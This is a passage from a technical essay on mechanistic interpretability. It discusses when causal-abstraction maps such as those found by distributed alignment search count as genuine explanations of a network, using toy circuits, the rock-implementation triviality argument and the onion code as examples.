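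Unmodified models showed little sign of the problem. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, when distributed alignment search was barred from using the direction it had found before and the state's main direction of variation. The search then rarely succeeded on verb agreement, but 49 of its 154 successes relied on such neurons. The low rates elsewhere are weak evidence that unusual combinations are rare, because the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

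The test uses the whole remaining network to produce the answer but checks individual neurons along the way, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one length for the reader. It needs natural examples of every answer, and it covers only MLP neurons at the last token. It can also miss a parasite feature if the swap moves the state only as far along the number direction as a real plural subject would, because the later neurons then stay within their ranges. In that case, the model's normal mechanism produces the verb, and the analyst's only mistake is to name gender as the cause.

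### Inputs that separate rival explanations

A natural requirement is to test a map on inputs it wasn't built for. In an untrained model, such a test showed that the map failed on new names, but the choice of new inputs matters.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in the data. It copies $x_1$ into a middle unit and then to the output, and ignores $x_2$. An analyst proposes an algorithm that copies its input to a middle variable and then to the output, and matches the algorithm's input to $x_2$ and its middle variable to the middle unit. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network and the algorithm give the same output, and their outputs still agree when the middle unit and the middle variable are both set to 0 or both set to 1. The algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the network on these inputs, although the analyst has matched its input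 to the wrong network input. More data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal won't reveal the mistake, but the input (1, 0) will, because the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0.

One reply is that causal claims always depend on assumptions about the inputs. They do, because for any finite set of inputs we could build a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on some other input, so no finite test can guarantee generalisation. Another reply is that the explanation should state its condition, $x_1 = x_2$. Its predictions would then be correct, and explanations that hold only on typical inputs can be useful, but it would still be wrong about which input the network uses.

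To find out, the analyst has to vary $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, which creates inputs that never occur in the data. A rule against all unnatural states would forbid the test that reveals the mistake. This is another reason to check what unnatural states do in the network rather than ban them.

### Which translations to admit

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before interpretability research. On a simple view, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes implementation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states. If we label the first 0, the second 1, the third 0 and so on, the rock counts as running a program that alternates between 0 and 1.

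David Chalmers replied that a computation's state has parts. Each part must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the computation specifies, even in situations that don't occur. The rock fails this requirement. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls the theorem of Sutter and colleagues a stronger triviality argument, because its maps satisfy causal conditions of this kind. The paper also says that such maps were strikingly difficult to learn. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first item, but reversible maps matched several other algorithms almost perfectly.

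The paper defines implementation relative to a class $\mathcal{C}$ of translations, which are invertible re-descriptions of a system. A network implements an algorithm relative to $\mathcal{C}$ if some translation in $\mathcal{C}$ turns the network into a system that the algorithm causally abstracts. A network implements few algorithms if $\mathcal{C}$ contains only rotations, but the triviality result applies if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every invertible function.

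The paper tentatively accepts even the unrestricted version as implementation, because the translation lets an analyst set each of the algorithm's variables separately and get the output that the algorithm predicts. A theory of causation based on control requires nothing more. But the paper denies that every implementation explains the system's behaviour.

Its main example uses the task with two pairs. One circuit follows the usual algorithm: it computes whether each pair matches, as $b_1$ and $b_2$, and then compares the two results. A second circuit has a unit $d_1$ for whether the first pair matches and a unit $d_2$ that computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. Its output copies $d_2$, and nothing reads $d_1$. We can translate the second circuit into the first by setting $b_1 = d_1$ and letting $b_2$ be 1 if $d_1 = d_2$ and 0 otherwise.

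Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The second circuit's state is $(d_1, d_2) = (1, 0)$, which translates to $(b_1, b_2) = (1, 0)$. We then copy $b_1$ from an input whose first pair doesn't match, which changes the translated state to $(0, 0)$. Translating back gives $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 1$, so the circuit outputs True, as the algorithm predicts when neither pair matches. The swap produces the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But $d_1$ has no effect on the output, and the swap succeeds only because the translation writes the new answer into $d_2$.

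A theorem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* suggests a rule that would exclude this translation. Here a block is a group of coordinates that together represent one variable, not a layer of a transformer. The rule would allow us to re-describe each block separately and move coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which belong together. These changes preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks, and no larger class of changes does. The translation above is outside this class because it mixes $d_1$ with $d_2$. Because of this mixing, setting $b_1$ to 1 makes $d_2$ equal to the current value of $b_2$ instead of giving it a fixed value.

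The theorem describes which changes preserve abstractions that we already have, so using it to restrict the search for new ones goes beyond what it proves. It also assumes a given division into blocks, and the residual stream has no obvious one. If we treated every neuron as its own block, the rule would exclude most of the rotations that distributed alignment search relies on.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks work in the same way without matching either to a written algorithm. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then checks how well linear maps can turn the hidden states of one network into those of another. In a test with six handwritten algorithms for detecting permutations, a score that runs from 0 to 1 averaged only 0.01 between networks that sort the numbers and networks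 that count them. A linear comparison should also separate the two circuits above, because $d_2$ is not a linear function of $b_1$ and $b_2$. The method doesn't identify which variables a network encodes, though, and it could treat linear and non-linear codes for the same variable as different.

### What counts as use by the system

We can exclude the second circuit by restricting translations, or by asking whether the circuit represents the first match at all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for part of a system to represent a property in a task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if two faces have the same expression but we set $b_2$ to 0, $b_2$ misrepresents them and the circuit gives the wrong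 answer.

We can say that a trained network misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one when describing what it computes. If a network occasionally treats two different shapes as the same, we can describe it with a simple algorithm that it sometimes fails to follow, or with a complicated one that includes every mistake. Under the second description, the network never misrepresents anything.

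The condition on use refers to the system rather than its next component. Read literally, it makes the whole remaining network the reader, because the system performs the task only when it gives an answer. But the paper's discussion of linear decoders describes the user as "some downstream system", which could be a single block.

The second circuit shows that specifying which later computation uses a state isn't enough to exclude gerrymandered encodings. The paper allows an operation on the system, not just a set of its states, to represent a property. It suggests that, on this reading, even the second circuit satisfies the conditions on information and use, because the operation that sets $b_1$ changes the output correctly. The circuit fails if we instead require some later unit to take $d_1$ as an input. The reader's length makes no difference, because the output is both the next step and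 the whole remaining network.

The paper resolves such cases by appealing to explanation. Researchers test only a small sample of behaviour and want to predict what a system will do on other inputs or after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two matches, we can predict that the child will also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. According to the paper, such predictions should work when the algorithm's variables are native to how the system operates. It cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

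However, the second circuit would also handle arrows correctly if they reached it through the same inputs as the faces, because $d_2$ is right for every combination. The difference is that holding $b_1$ at 0 makes the first circuit give wrong answers, while holding $d_1$ at 0 has no effect on the second. Generalisation therefore excludes this translation only if the explanation must predict the effects of changes inside the circuit as well as answers to new inputs.

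### Two non-linear codes under the same tests

The second circuit can serve as an example of a gerrymandered map, and the onion code of Csordás and colleagues as an example of a genuine non-linear code. In the simplified onion code, the sequence $a, b, a$ has the hidden state (1.16, 0.4). To change the second symbol to $a$, we subtract 0.4 times $b$ and add 0.4 times $a$, which gives (1.56, 0). This is exactly the natural state for $a, a, a$. The questions in the table are whether the second circuit encodes the first match and whether the onion code encodes the second symbol.

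| Test | First match in the second circuit | Second symbol in the onion code |
|---|---|---|
| Can linear maps isolate the variable and swap it correctly? | No | No |
| Do non-linear swaps work on every input? | Yes | Yes |
| Do those swaps always lead to natural states? | Yes | Yes |
| Does changing the variable, and nothing else in the state, affect the next output? | No | No |
| Does it affect any later output? | No | Yes |

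Both codes fail if the analyst may use only linear maps, and both pass tests on new inputs and checks for natural states. A control task may not help either, because the circuit's two units contain no information about which shape came first. No map could install that variable there, so the first match would look selective by comparison.

Only the last row separates the two codes, and only if the reader spans more than one step. Editing the second symbol leaves the network's next output at $a$ but changes the output after that from $b$ to $a$, so a one-step reader would not detect the change. In the circuit, changing $d_1$ has no effect, however long the reader is.

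The verdict on the circuit also depends on what "nothing else" means. If the circuit's units are $d_1$ and $d_2$, we keep $d_2$ fixed and the output stays the same. If the units are the two matches, we keep $b_2$ fixed, which forces $d_2$ to change, and the output changes too. The wiring supports the first choice, because the output reads $d_2$ and nothing reads $d_1$. In a residual stream, the wiring is a much weaker guide, because many blocks read overlapping combinations of the same numbers.
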